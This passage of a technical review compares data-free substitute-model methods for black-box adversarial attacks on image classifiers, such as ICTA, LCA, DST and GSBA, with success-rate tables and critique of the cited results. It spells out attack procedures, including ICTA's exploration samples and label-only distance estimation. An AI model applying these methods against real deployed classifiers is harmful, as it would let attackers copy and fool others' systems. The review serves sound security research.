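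The results are closer together against the Azure example model, where most methods do well. Zhou and colleagues reported 96.42% for DaST using BIM with probability access and about 2 million queries. Wang and colleagues reported 92.48% after 20 million queries, and Zhang and colleagues reported 78.91% after only 10,000.

The diffusion results need particular caution. The substitute trains first on Stable Diffusion images without querying T, and then on T's outputs for some of those images. Its training has no boundary term, yet its untargeted BIM rate on CIFAR-10 was 98.68%, which at face value is another case of good images outweighing a boundary term. But with probability access, all six of the method's CIFAR-100 rates are exactly 1.00 point higher than the corresponding CIFAR-10 rates, and the same is true of all six DFME rates. Separate experiments on two datasets are very unlikely to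 produce that pattern. The paper doesn't explain it, so neither set of rates is strong evidence.

### Accuracy, fidelity and attack success

A data-free attacker would like to know whether S is good enough before using it. Zhang and colleagues plotted the accuracy and attack success of their substitutes during training and found the two "highly correlated". This correlation has the same weakness as the one in *Explore the vulnerability of black-box models via diffusion models*, because training improves S in many respects at once.

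The diffusion experiment's figures are also hard to reconcile with each other. In the runs behind its correlation, the substitute needed 200,000 queries to reach 87.8% accuracy, but elsewhere in the paper a substitute with probability access reached 88.8% with 5,000. The accuracies used in the correlation look like those of the label-only runs, while the success rate of 99.32% is much closer to the results with probability access. If accuracy and success rate came from different kinds of access, they are weak evidence of how one depends on the other.

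In the same paper, the substitute's accuracy kept rising during the first training stage, which involves no queries, but its attack success peaked within about five epochs and then declined. The researchers recommend stopping early if the aim is to attack. One plausible explanation is that the substitute was getting better at the classification task without becoming more similar to the target, since it had not yet been trained on any of the target's outputs.

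Accuracy predicts attack success even less well when different methods are compared. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues' substitute was much more accurate than the one from DFME's long run (61.9% against 43.9%), but its success rate was only 0.2 points higher. Meng and colleagues used the real training data to train substitutes for a CIFAR-100 ResNet-50 with several methods. ICTA produced the best attack results, although its substitute accuracy was relatively low.

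Fidelity measures agreement with T, but on test images it depends heavily on accuracy, and the two can't differ by much when T makes few errors. In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2025) tested 180 attack configurations against each of three CIFAR-10 targets with label-only access. Their substitutes reproduced T's labels much more reliably where T was right than where it was wrong. Oliynyk and colleagues studied model theft, so they did not measure attack success.

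DFME's result suggests that untargeted attacks don't need high fidelity. If T's accuracy were about 94.5%, like that of Meng and colleagues' ResNet-34, a substitute with 43.9% accuracy could agree with T on at most 49.4% of the test images, even if it reproduced every one of T's mistakes. An attack can still work because it only needs a direction that lowers T's probability for the correct class. S may have learned which features count towards "cat" without weighing them well enough to classify most cats correctly.

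Perfect fidelity doesn't guarantee the highest success rate, either. Meng and colleagues compared attacks computed on ICTA substitutes with white-box attacks on T, which are equivalent to using a perfect copy. The substitutes never did better with BIM or PGD, but with FGSM they did better on five of twelve targets. On one of those five, a CIFAR-10 GoogLeNet, the substitute's examples succeeded 77.73% of the time and the white-box examples 63.84%.

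The supplement attributes this to the randomness of FGSM's single step. Sampling error would be about 1.5 points for 1,000 examples, which is too small to explain a 14-point difference. S may also have smoother gradients than T, which would make its gradient at the original image a better guide to the effect of a full step.

Meng and colleagues also tried to measure boundary similarity directly. They started from images, moved in random directions, and calculated how much the regions of S and T overlapped. The table pairs each similarity score with the untargeted PGD rate from their main data-free comparison.

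| Dataset | DST | Zhang and colleagues | ICTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.80 (71.26%) | 0.87 (97.54%) | 0.93 (99.19%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.71 (59.46%) | 0.77 (91.18%) | 0.88 (99.25%) |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.55 (33.52%) | 0.57 (65.01%) | 0.82 (93.39%) |

Similarity and attack success rank the nine cases in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.95. Accuracy tracks attack success less closely, but some of the 0.95 correlation must come from the datasets, since harder ones lower both similarity and attack success. Within Tiny ImageNet, a difference of 0.02 in similarity goes with a difference of 31 points in attack success, so similarity doesn't predict attack success precisely. Random directions may also miss the parts of the boundary that an attack would cross. The comparison leaves out LCA, so it can't show whether output matching on better images also brings S's boundary closer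 to T's.

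## Targeted attacks and the relations between classes

Untargeted success rates close to 100% make it hard to distinguish between good substitutes. Targeted attacks are harder, because only one wrong class counts as a success. When Meng and colleagues trained ICTA substitutes on T's own training images, 96.56% of the untargeted PGD examples succeeded against a Tiny ImageNet VGG-19, but only 46.31% of the targeted ones did. Targeted PGD computed on T itself succeeded 97.81% of the time, so suitable examples existed for nearly every image. PGD on the substitute reliably found a direction out of the correct class, but often not one into the class the attacker had chosen.

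### The case for copying how classes are arranged

Meng and colleagues argue that output matching trains S on T's outputs for single images and ignores the rest of T's decision space. They say boundary terms like those of Zhang and colleagues go further, but only match S's class boundaries to T's. A targeted attack also depends on which class lies in which direction, and how far away it is. Meng and colleagues call these directions and distances the inter-class topology. If S shares T's topology, a step towards "dog" on S should also be a step towards "dog" on T.

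The example with swapped classes supports the core of this argument, because a substitute can place the edges of every class correctly and still send each targeted attack in the wrong direction. But the argument is unfair to the earlier boundary methods. Zhang and colleagues' L_bd compares complete output vectors, so if S labels an image "dog" and T labels it "truck", the loss moves S towards "truck" in particular. Sun and colleagues generate images that lie between each class and all the others. A better criticism of L_bd is that it leaves out T's outputs beyond the edge of a class.

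The formal definition of the topology is also hard to connect to an attack. Meng and colleagues treat each output vector as a node and the relation between two output vectors as an edge, and they consider two topologies aligned when all nodes and edges match. This criterion is nearly the same as the graph loss that DST already uses.

Such edges contain little information when T is confident. Suppose T returns almost exactly (1, 0, 0) for a cat, (0, 1, 0) for a dog and (0, 0, 1) for a truck. Any two of these outputs are about 1.41 apart, whether a small change to the cat image could make T label it "dog" or only "truck". An attack moves through the space of images, and the outputs for separate images don't show how T classifies the images between them.

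DST's ablation gives no clear sign that the edges help targeted attacks more than untargeted ones. On MNIST, adding the graph loss raised Wang and colleagues' targeted PGD rate by 14.2 points, from 38.21% to 52.40%, and the untargeted rate by 10.3 points. On CIFAR-100, it raised the targeted rate by 3.0 points and the untargeted rate by 3.5.

Meng and colleagues drop the edges from their final method because aligning every pair of samples would be too complex. Instead, they query T at displaced copies of each image. This also fits their argument more closely, because querying a displaced copy shows what T returns in a particular direction from the image.

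### The targeted results

The table gives the targeted PGD rates (%) from Meng and colleagues' data-free comparison. The attacker can see the target model's output probabilities and has the same query budgets as in the untargeted attacks.

| Target model | DST | Zhang and colleagues | LCA | ICTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 17.07 | 57.47 | 75.39 | 79.57 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 19.33 | 64.05 | 79.98 | 91.40 |
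| CIFAR-10, GoogLeNet | 18.89 | 39.83 | 78.18 | 84.57 |
| CIFAR-100, MobileNetV2 | 18.46 | 44.11 | 51.61 | 70.56 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 24.65 | 54.78 | 51.50 | 74.49 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 8.55 | 20.01 | 12.45 | 43.02 |
| Tiny ImageNet, VGG-19 | 5.87 | 15.01 | 15.45 | 33.41 |

ICTA leads on every target. The fairest comparison is with LCA, which supplies ICTA's images, and ICTA leads it by 4 to 31 points. On the CIFAR datasets, this lead is much larger than in untargeted attacks.

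LCA has no boundary term, yet it beats Zhang and colleagues' method on five of the seven targets, so suitable images matter for targeted attacks too. It leads by 16 to 38 points on the three CIFAR-10 targets. LCA reaches 75% to 80% on these targets, which would be impossible if S learned nothing from output matching about how classes are arranged.

Even DST's low targeted success rates are above chance. Its untargeted examples fooled the CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 71.26% of the time. If the resulting wrong classes had been random, about 8% of all examples would have landed in any given target class, but DST's targeted rate was 19.33%. For the Tiny ImageNet VGG-19, the same calculation gives 0.2%, while the targeted rate was 5.87%. This comparison is rough because the targeted and untargeted attacks produce different examples.

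Meng and colleagues don't say how they chose the target class for each image. It is probably easier to get a cat misclassified as a dog than as a truck, so the choice affects the success rates. It should affect the ranking of the methods less, provided that every method had the same targets.

### Position exploration samples

ICTA's displaced copies are called position exploration samples. Training on one image works as follows:

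1. The attacker takes an image x with class y.
2. They pick any other class, y_arb, and a random strength φ.
3. They move the image one step towards y_arb according to S: x_pes = x − φ · ∇ₓL(S(x), y_arb).
4. They query T with both x and x_pes, and train S on the two answers.

The step uses the full gradient, whereas FGSM and BIM use only its signs. The perturbation is unbounded, and the sample may leave the valid range of pixel values. Meng and colleagues reason that BIM's repeated small steps cluster examples near the centre of the chosen class, while single steps of different lengths cover more of the decision space.

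Ideally, the attacker would follow T's gradient, but it has access only to S's. Early in training, a step towards "dog" on S may lead to "truck" on T. The disagreement is still useful because it corrects S in a direction that a targeted attack would take.

The full loss is

L = λ₁ D(T(x), S(x)) + λ₂ D(T(x_pes), S(x_pes)) + λ₃ L_CE

where D is a distance between output vectors and L_CE is the usual classification loss. Meng and colleagues set λ₁ and λ₃ to 1 and λ₂ to 10, with one exploration sample per image. A mismatch at the displaced copy therefore counts ten times as much as an equal mismatch at the original image.

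ICTA is thus also a form of output matching, applied mainly to inputs away from the training images. Its two matching terms have the same form as the AST loss, but with displaced copies instead of bounded adversarial examples and a larger weight on them. Neither term compares the positions of different classes, so S learns those positions only by reproducing T's outputs at enough displaced inputs.

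Most exploration samples may not be very far from the data. The strength φ is the absolute value of a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 3, so about 44% of its values fall below 1 and about 8% exceed 3. According to Meng, most samples stay near the original class and a few reach distant positions. The distance also depends on the length of S's gradient, and the published settings don't include distances in pixel values.

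In the supplement, Meng compares five ways of setting φ, using a CIFAR-100 ResNet-50 as the target. The averages in the table follow from the distributions.

| How φ is set | Average φ | Targeted PGD success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1 | 1.00 | 64.38 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | 0.50 | 74.81 |
| Uniform between 0 and 3 | 1.50 | 76.58 |
| Normal, variance 1 | 0.80 | 75.54 |
| Normal, variance 3 | 1.38 | 79.34 |

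Varying the strength seems to matter more than its average. The fixed strength does at least 10 points worse than any other setting, although its average is between those of the others. The last setting beats the uniform range from 0 to 3 by 2.8 points. Meng attributes this to the uniform range's many distant samples, but a gap this small could be chance if each rate comes from about 1,000 adversarial examples.

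Meng found that one exploration sample per image was most efficient, because S is too inaccurate early in training to place the samples well and each additional sample requires another query.

### How much comes from the distance

ICTA sets D to the DIST distance. Huang, You and colleagues (2022) introduced DIST in *Knowledge Distillation from A Stronger Teacher* because a small network often cannot reproduce a stronger network's probabilities exactly. On ImageNet, a ResNet-18 reached 73.4% accuracy when trained without a larger network, 72.6% when trained to match a strong ResNet-50 with KL divergence, and 74.5% when trained to match it with DIST.

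DIST rests on the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line:

d(S(x), T(x)) = 1 − corr(S(x), T(x))

One part of the loss computes this across the classes for each image. Another part computes it across the images in a batch for each class, so that S also learns which images T scores highest for a class such as "cat".

The correlation doesn't change if S's probabilities are all closer together or further apart by the same factor. Take the digit to which T gives 0.7 for "7", 0.2 for "1" and 0.1 for "9", and compare two imperfect copies:

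| S's output for "7", "1", "9" | L2 distance | 1 − correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.52, 0.27, 0.22 (less confident, same pattern) | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.20 (last two classes swapped) | 0.14 | 0.05 |

L2 distance penalises the less confident copy more, whereas DIST penalises only the copy that ranks the less likely classes in the wrong order. The wrong ranking matters more to an attacker who wants T to output "1". If the correlation across classes were 1 at every input, S and T would rank the classes identically, so their class regions would coincide even if their probabilities differed. An output-matching loss can therefore already include relations between classes.

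Meng and colleagues' ablation suggests that this accounts for a sizeable part of ICTA's advantage. The table shows targeted success rates (%), apparently for a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 and substitutes trained on the same real data.

| Loss for S | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error, original images only | 4.31 | 42.14 | 46.14 |
| DIST, original images only | 4.11 | 55.52 | 57.67 |
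| Exploration samples, squared error in at least one term | 7.64–7.82 | 64.20–73.42 | 71.70–79.09 |
| Exploration samples, DIST in both terms | 8.52 | 72.79 | 79.34 |

The PGD rate rises by 33.2 points from the simplest version to the full method. Changing the distance accounts for 11.5 of those points, without exploration samples or extra queries, and adding the samples accounts for the other 21.7.

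Meng and colleagues compare the methods under equal query budgets but state no budget for the ablation, so it is unclear whether the versions with and without exploration samples used the same number of queries. Each exploration sample requires a separate query, which means the full method would need twice as many queries for the same number of training images. In the comparison between methods, the equal budgets mean that ICTA used about half as many original images as LCA and still did better.

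Another ablation comes closer to a fair test. Meng and colleagues replaced the exploration samples with BIM examples or ordinary images, which also require T's outputs. They report that all three kinds of sample helped, but exploration samples helped most. They show the results only in a plot.

Adding exploration samples to DIST matching roughly halved the failure rates of both kinds of attack, from 42.33% to 20.66% for targeted PGD and from 1.20% to 0.50% for untargeted attacks. The gain looks much more specific to targeted attacks when measured in percentage points than as a proportion of failures. The untargeted change is imprecise because it amounts to about 7 examples in 1,000, but the ablation cannot show that the samples correct relations between classes in particular. They may instead improve the match along the paths that attacks take, which would help both kinds of attack and be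 easier to see where more attacks had been failing.

### Whether boundary similarity explains the difference

The boundary-similarity scores, which measure how far the decision regions of S and T overlap, don't settle the question either. Meng and colleagues don't say whether overlap requires both models to give the same new class after the original label changes. If the score covers only the original class, a substitute that swaps two neighbouring classes could still score perfectly.

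Across the nine combinations of dataset and method, similarity has a rank correlation of 0.92 with targeted PGD success and 0.95 with untargeted success. A good measure of how classes are arranged should track targeted success more closely than untargeted success. Meng and colleagues don't name their targets, so both correlations depend on the assumption that the scores refer to the same targets as the main comparison.

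On Tiny ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues' method and DST have almost the same similarity (0.57 and 0.55), but their targeted rates on the VGG-19 are 15.01% and 5.87%. Their untargeted rates also differ widely. ICTA has a similarity of 0.82 on the same dataset and a targeted rate of 33.41%. On CIFAR-100, Zhang and colleagues' method has a lower similarity than this (0.77) but a higher targeted rate (54.78%). The same similarity is probably less useful when there are 200 classes to tell apart instead of 100.

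### Attacks computed on T itself

The table compares the targeted success rates (%) of white-box attacks, which represent attacks on a perfect copy of T, with those of attacks on ICTA substitutes trained on real data.

| Target model | FGSM on T | FGSM on S | PGD on T | PGD on S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-34 | 28.79 | 34.69 | 100.00 | 96.63 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 19.66 | 30.25 | 98.21 | 85.67 |
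| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 3.05 | 8.52 | 99.25 | 79.34 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 10.25 | 10.04 | 99.74 | 57.85 |
| Tiny ImageNet, MobileNetV2 | 15.71 | 8.74 | 99.92 | 51.18 |

With PGD, attacking T always works better than attacking the substitute, and the gap widens as the number of classes grows. With FGSM, attacking the substitute works better on eight of Meng and colleagues' twelve targets, including all four CIFAR-100 targets. As with untargeted FGSM, chance probably doesn't explain the larger gaps, such as 3.05% versus 8.52%.

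PGD on T reaches the chosen class 99.25% of the time on the same CIFAR-100 target, which implies that FGSM fails there because its single step goes in the wrong direction. A substitute's gradient can be less accurate at the original image and still point more directly at a class region farther away. Training on exploration samples may encourage this, because each sample lies at the end of a single step towards some class. Adding these samples roughly doubled the targeted FGSM rate in the ablation.

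However, other substitutes also beat T without such training. In the data-free comparison, all six methods had a higher targeted FGSM rate than T itself (3.05%) against the CIFAR-100 ResNet-50. DST had the highest rate, 10.22%, but reached only 24.65% with PGD. The targeted FGSM rate therefore depends on more than S's resemblance to T, and a high rate is poor evidence of that resemblance.

White-box rates also help explain low targeted success rates. On MNIST, BIM attacks built with Zhang and colleagues' substitute succeeded 36.82% of the time when targeted and 97.46% when untargeted, even though MNIST is the easiest of their datasets to classify. The substitute may have learned the relations between the digit classes poorly, or it may be that few images could be made to classify as the chosen digit within the bound, even by attacking T directly. Telling these explanations apart requires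 a white-box rate for the same target.

### The same methods in other papers

No independent group appears to have published a rerun of ICTA. All its results come from Meng and colleagues, three of whom also worked on LCA. Their reruns of older methods allow a partial check.

Meng and colleagues reran Zhang and colleagues' method and got similar results. Zhang and colleagues reported targeted PGD rates of 69.14% on CIFAR-10 and 52.54% on CIFAR-100 with 250,000 queries. Meng and colleagues obtained 64.05% on CIFAR-10 with 2 million queries and 54.78% on CIFAR-100 with 3 million. The much larger budgets brought no clear improvement, so a shortage of queries is unlikely to have limited this method.

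The results for DST and LCA vary much more. The table shows targeted PGD rates (%) from the papers that introduced DST, LCA and ICTA.

| Target model | DST, Wang and colleagues | DST, Shao and colleagues | DST, Meng and colleagues | LCA, Shao and colleagues | LCA, Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 44.71 | 32.50 | 17.07 | 35.19 | 75.39 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 23.01 | 22.54 | 24.65 | 51.63 | 51.50 |
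| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 22.94 | 22.47 | 8.55 | 26.79 | 12.45 |

Different perturbation sizes probably explain the drop on Tiny ImageNet. Shao and colleagues used the same budget of 3 million queries there but report an average L2 distance of about 4.9 between the original and altered images. With pixel values between 0 and 1, Meng and colleagues' bound of 8/255 allows a distance of at most 3.5 for images of this size.

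The close agreement on CIFAR-100 may be a coincidence. Shao and colleagues' average changes on that target were 5.0 for DST and 3.2 for LCA, while a bound of 8/255 allows at most 1.7. They also used a third as many queries. The effects of smaller changes and more queries may have cancelled out.

On the CIFAR-10 VGG-16, the perturbations in Shao and colleagues' paper averaged about 1.2 for both methods, which is within the limit Meng and colleagues set. LCA's rate more than doubled between the papers, from 35.19% to 75.39%, while DST's fell by almost half. A budget four times as large might explain LCA's increase but not DST's decline. LCA ranks above DST in both papers, but its lead on this target is 3 points in one and 58 in the other. The size of ICTA's lead may depend as strongly on the experimental settings.

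## Conditions under which each approach is expected to fail

Output matching should do worst when the target model returns only labels. A boundary constraint should become harder to meet as the number of classes grows, because the substitute has more boundaries to copy. Both approaches should do worse when the target's architecture is unlike the substitute's or when the target's owner has defended it.

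### When T returns only labels

How much an attacker learns from a label depends on how close the image is to the decision boundary. A label adds a full bit of information when two classes are equally likely, but only 0.08 bits on average when S can already predict T's label with 99% certainty. Images near the boundary should therefore lose less of their value than other images when T returns only labels instead of probabilities.

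Sun and colleagues, whose generator produces images near S's boundary, compared the two kinds of access on nine targets. The table gives untargeted PGD success rates (%) for two of those targets.

| Method | CIFAR-10 VGG-16, probabilities | CIFAR-10 VGG-16, labels | Tiny ImageNet ResNet-50, probabilities | Tiny ImageNet ResNet-50, labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaST | 32.45 | 19.34 | 28.81 | 16.28 |
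| AST | 42.31 | 26.92 | 34.28 | 28.31 |
| Sun and colleagues | 77.54 | 75.00 | 62.81 | 60.98 |

Across the nine targets, DaST lost between 34% and 55% of its untargeted success, while the near-boundary method lost between 1% and 5%. These losses fit the prediction, but AST's do not. AST trains S on adversarial examples, which is a boundary constraint, yet it still lost between 17% and 52%.

The 4,000 real photographs that Sun and colleagues give their discriminator explain part of the difference. In their CIFAR-10 ablation, a generator trained only to produce images of the intended class lost 45% of its success when T returned only labels. Adding the discriminator reduced this drop to 14%, and adding the two loss terms that place images near the boundary and spread them along it reduced it to 3%. On CIFAR-100, the discriminator barely changed the drop (28% without it and 26% with it), but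 the full method reduced it to 5%. Near-boundary images therefore seem to help under label-only access, although most of the improvement on CIFAR-10 came from the photographs.

Label-only access removes only the squared error from Sun and colleagues' loss for the substitute model S and leaves the cross-entropy, whereas a method that relies entirely on matching probabilities has to replace its whole loss.

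Targeted attacks should depend more on the probabilities, because a single label contains nothing about the order of the less likely classes. The near-boundary method did lose more of its targeted success, between 3% and 21%. DaST lost between 26% and 62% on eight of the nine targets. Against the CIFAR-10 VGG-16, its targeted rate fell only from 16.28% to 15.92%, but the probability-trained substitute had performed unusually badly there.

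Meng and colleagues found a different pattern. The table shows PGD success rates (%) with probabilities and then with labels.

| Method | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-100, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | CIFAR-100, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DaST | 64.22 → 67.72 | 47.40 → 36.57 | 18.61 → 19.28 | 11.41 → 5.20 |
| DST | 71.26 → 80.42 | 59.46 → 48.50 | 19.33 → 23.85 | 24.65 → 4.59 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 97.54 → 98.98 | 91.18 → 90.20 | 64.05 → 69.25 | 54.78 → 40.17 |
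| LCA | 97.30 → 98.48 | 96.49 → 94.55 | 79.98 → 82.18 | 51.50 → 49.85 |
| ICTA | 99.19 → 99.49 | 99.25 → 98.53 | 91.40 → 93.10 | 74.49 → 61.71 |

All ten CIFAR-10 rates are higher with labels than with probabilities, and all ten CIFAR-100 rates are lower. An attacker who receives probabilities can keep the top class and ignore the rest, so hiding the probabilities cannot in principle help the attacker. The CIFAR-10 gains probably come from the change of loss, since cross-entropy corrects confident mistakes faster than squared error.

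The attacker also loses little on CIFAR-10 when the target returns only labels. The target there appears to be a ResNet-34 with 94.53% accuracy, and a network that accurate usually assigns nearly all the probability to one class. The CIFAR-100 target, apparently a ResNet-50, has 79.3% accuracy, so its probabilities are likely to be more spread out and to add more information to the label. The CIFAR-10 attack also gets more labels per class, 200,000 from two million queries, compared with 30,000 from three million on CIFAR-100. Meng and colleagues did not test these explanations separately.

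DST's targeted success rate on CIFAR-100 fell by more than four-fifths, the steepest drop in the table. If the attacker has to represent each label as a one-hot vector, every distance in DST's graph is either 0 or 1.41, and in a random batch from 100 classes nearly all are 1.41. The graph then gives S no information beyond which images share a class.

On CIFAR-100, ICTA's targeted rate fell by 13 points, while the rate for LCA, which only matches outputs, fell by less than 2. This also contradicts the simple prediction that output matching would lose the most. ICTA remained ahead, but its lead shrank from 23 points to 12. Much of the value of ICTA's exploration samples seems to come from the probabilities that T returns for them.

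Moraffah and Liu (2024) reran DaST against five targets in *A Generative Approach to Surrogate-based Black-box Attacks*, and their results are closer to those of Meng and colleagues than to those of Sun and colleagues. When DaST used labels instead of probabilities, its untargeted success rate changed by between −1.9 and +2.9 points on CIFAR-10 and fell by 2.6 and 7.5 points on CIFAR-100. Training length may explain some of the disagreement. In Zhou and colleagues' Azure experiment, the label-only substitute needed ten times as many queries to converge, so a comparison that stops early would exaggerate how much worse the attack performs without probabilities.

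### Soft labels from boundary distances

An attacker can also recover something like probabilities from labels. Zi Wang (2021), who did not work on AST or DST, does this in *Zero-Shot Knowledge Distillation from a Decision-Based Black-Box Model* by measuring how far an image is from each of T's boundaries. The idea is that T would probably assign more probability to a class whose region is close by.

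For an image x that T assigns to class m, the method works as follows for every other class n:

1. Take some images of class n and move from x towards each of them in a straight line. A binary search finds the point where T's label changes to n.
2. Add small random changes to that point, query T with each result and average the directions that produce the label n. This gives an estimate of the direction perpendicular to the boundary.
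3. Step in that direction and search again on the line back to x, which usually finds a boundary point closer to x.
4. Repeat until the distance stops shrinking or the queries run out. The final distance is r_n.

Wang then converts the distances into logits:

a_n = (1/r_n) / R² for each other class n, and a_m = 1/R

where R is the sum of 1/r_n over the other classes. A softmax turns the logits into a soft label, and S trains on it as if T had returned it.

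Suppose T labels a digit "7", and the digit is 2 units from the boundary with "1" and 4 units from the boundary with "9". With no other classes, R is 0.75 and the logits are 1.33 for "7", 0.89 for "1" and 0.44 for "9". Wang divides the logits by 0.3 before the softmax, which gives probabilities of 0.78, 0.18 and 0.04. If both distances doubled, the probability of "7" would rise to 0.95.

This combines the two approaches. S minimises a distance between output vectors, as in output matching, but the vector it matches describes T's boundaries. This vector might be more useful to an attacker than T's real probabilities, because r_n is the size of the change needed to reach class n. However, r_n is a straight-line distance, while most of the attacks described so far limit the largest change to any pixel.

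Wang studied model compression and measured only accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a half-width AlexNet reached 77.28% when trained on the correct labels, 77.81% when the larger network's probabilities were added, and 78.30% when the distance-based soft labels were added instead. Soft labels built from random distances gave 77.04%, so the measured distances contain useful information. Without real data, the same network reached 59.46%. In that setting, Wang moved random noise away from T's boundaries to make it resemble training data, while Sun and colleagues do the opposite.

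The attacker's main obstacle is the number of queries. Wang reports good results with a binary search of about 100 queries and tried between 1,000 and 20,000 for the full procedure. These counts appear to be per image, since each image has its own distances and a single estimate of the perpendicular direction takes 200 queries. At 100 queries per image, the 250,000 queries that Zhang and colleagues used would cover 2,500 images. At 1,000 per image, labelling all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images would take 50 million queries. Each search also ends at a point that T misclassifies, so the attacker may already have an adversarial example for that image. The substitute would then be worth training only for attacks on new images.

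Label-only access therefore makes information about the less likely classes expensive, but does not remove it.

### More classes, more boundaries

With k classes, k(k − 1)/2 pairs might share a boundary. The table shows how this number grows with k and how many queries per pair Meng and colleagues' budgets allow.

| Dataset | Classes | Pairs | Query budget | Queries per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
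| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 45 | 2 million | 44,444 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 4,950 | 3 million | 606 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 19,900 | 3 million | 151 |

With many classes, a boundary term that uses only a few images at a time will miss most of the class pairs that matter. Some pairs will never matter, because no small change to a real photograph of one class leads to the other. If S and T disagree on a tenth of a batch of 500 images, Zhang and colleagues' L_bd gives extra weight to 50 images. Those 50 could include at least one for every pair if there are ten classes, but they cover at most 0.25% of the pairs if there are 200.

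To work as designed, the loss that Sun and colleagues use to spread images along the boundary needs at least as many images of each class as there are other classes. For CIFAR-10, they generated 135 images per class at a time, or 15 for each of the nine other classes. Hardware limits forced them down to 10 images per class for CIFAR-100, where each class has 99 others, and to 8 for Tiny ImageNet, where each has 199. A single update can therefore place a class's images near at most about 10% of the other classes in CIFAR-100 and 4% in Tiny ImageNet, although later updates can reach others.

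Output matching with probabilities has an advantage here because every output from T includes a value for every class. But when T is confident, most of those values are close to zero, and differences between tiny probabilities contribute very little to a squared error.

Increasing the number of classes should reduce the success of targeted attacks more than untargeted ones, because targeted attacks need S to place the boundary with one particular class correctly. Meng and colleagues' comparison with white-box attacks supports this. Targeted PGD on ICTA substitutes trained on real data achieved 86% to 97% of the white-box success rate on CIFAR-10, 71% to 80% on CIFAR-100 and 47% to 58% on Tiny ImageNet. For untargeted PGD, the share was always at least 96%.

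The boundary constraints lost less effectiveness than output matching as the number of classes grew. In the data-free comparison, the targeted success rate fell by 84% for LCA, 69% for Zhang and colleagues' method and 53% for ICTA between the CIFAR-10 ResNet-34 and the Tiny ImageNet ResNet-50. ICTA's drop may be smaller because it aims each exploration sample at a randomly chosen class, so the attacker does not depend on such samples turning up by chance. About half of its three million queries go to these samples, though on Tiny ImageNet that provides only about 38 for each of the 39,800 combinations of starting class and chosen class. The DIST distance may also help.

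The datasets also differ in more than the number of classes. Tiny ImageNet images have four times as many pixels, and its target models are only 60% to 66% accurate.

### Modelling the images near the boundary

Moraffah and Liu argue that an ordinary substitute cannot learn T's boundaries accurately from a limited number of samples. Their alternative to copying every boundary is GSBA, in which the attacker uses a generator to model the images near those boundaries and takes the adversarial examples directly from it.

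The generator G receives random noise z and a class y. Like Sun and colleagues' generator, it trains against a discriminator, with losses that place its images near a boundary and spread them across the neighbouring classes. Moraffah and Liu also show the discriminator BIM adversarial examples alongside real photographs, so that G learns to produce both kinds of image. To attack an image x with target class t, the attacker searches for the noise z that makes G(z, t) most similar to x. If the result lies within the perturbation bound, it becomes the adversarial example. For an untargeted attack, the attacker repeats the search for every wrong class and keeps the closest result.

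The table shows success rates (%) against a CIFAR-10 VGG-16 and a CIFAR-100 ResNet-50 with probability access. The first row is for PGD on an ordinary substitute trained on G's images.

| Version | CIFAR-10, untargeted | CIFAR-100, untargeted | CIFAR-10, targeted | CIFAR-100, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on an ordinary substitute | 73.9 | 82.7 | 50.9 | 44.2 |
| Generator trained on real images | 62.2 | 76.0 | 41.1 | 38.2 |
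| Adding adversarial examples | 67.9 | 78.2 | 43.9 | 45.5 |
| Adding the near-boundary loss | 86.4 | 93.1 | 53.6 | 54.1 |
| Adding the spreading loss (full GSBA) | 92.3 | 99.7 | 62.4 | 59.5 |

GSBA's targeted rate falls by 3 points between 10 and 100 classes, compared with almost 7 for the ordinary substitute. GSBA's untargeted rate rises, possibly because the attacker can choose the closest of 99 results instead of nine. Under label-only access, the targeted rates are 54.3% and 56.5%.

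In GSBA, Moraffah and Liu still train the substitute S by output matching, and they use it to decide which images are near a boundary. If S has a boundary in the wrong place, G will learn to produce images there. The near-boundary loss as printed also appears to have the wrong sign, since minimising it would make S more confident in the original class.

The untargeted result for CIFAR-100 is surprisingly high. For 99.7% of test photographs, G would have to produce an image of another class that differs from the photograph by no more than the bound, which requires a generator that can reproduce almost any photograph very precisely. Moraffah and Liu also describe the attack as taking one step, compared with 250 or more for PGD, but their count excludes the search for z. Their two ablation tables give identical PGD rates for different pairs of target models, so at least one table must have the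 wrong target names.

### Architectures unlike the substitute's

Output matching can leave the substitute with different gradients from the target even when their outputs are close, and this risk should be greatest when their architectures differ most. For example, convolutional networks combine neighbouring pixels layer by layer, whereas vision transformers divide an image into patches and relate every patch to all the others.

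Among convolutional networks, the choice of substitute architecture may matter little if the training images are good. Sun and colleagues attacked a CIFAR-10 VGG-16 with six kinds of convolutional substitute, and their untargeted success rates with probability access ranged from 73.04% to 79.31%. A ResNet-34 did best, and a VGG-16, T's own architecture, came fifth with 74.60%. In Papernot and colleagues' earlier MNIST experiment, however, the substitute with T's architecture did best.

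*Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Spatial Adversarial Alignment* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2025) studies larger differences on ImageNet. The method fine-tunes a trained network to resemble a second one, the witness model. The witness is usually not T, because the attacker doesn't know T. But the paper also reports attacks on each witness, and those results come closest to substitute training. The table gives untargeted success rates (%) against the witness, with pixel changes of up to 16/255. Swin-B and ViT-B are transformers, and the other models are convolutional.

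| Network used for the attack | Witness | Before fine-tuning | After matching outputs | After the full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | Swin-B | 42.1 | 38.1 | 50.2 |
| DenseNet-121 | ResNet-50 | 69.6 | 65.8 | 80.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Swin-B | 33.0 | 33.6 | 41.9 |
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 55.1 | 87.1 | 94.6 |
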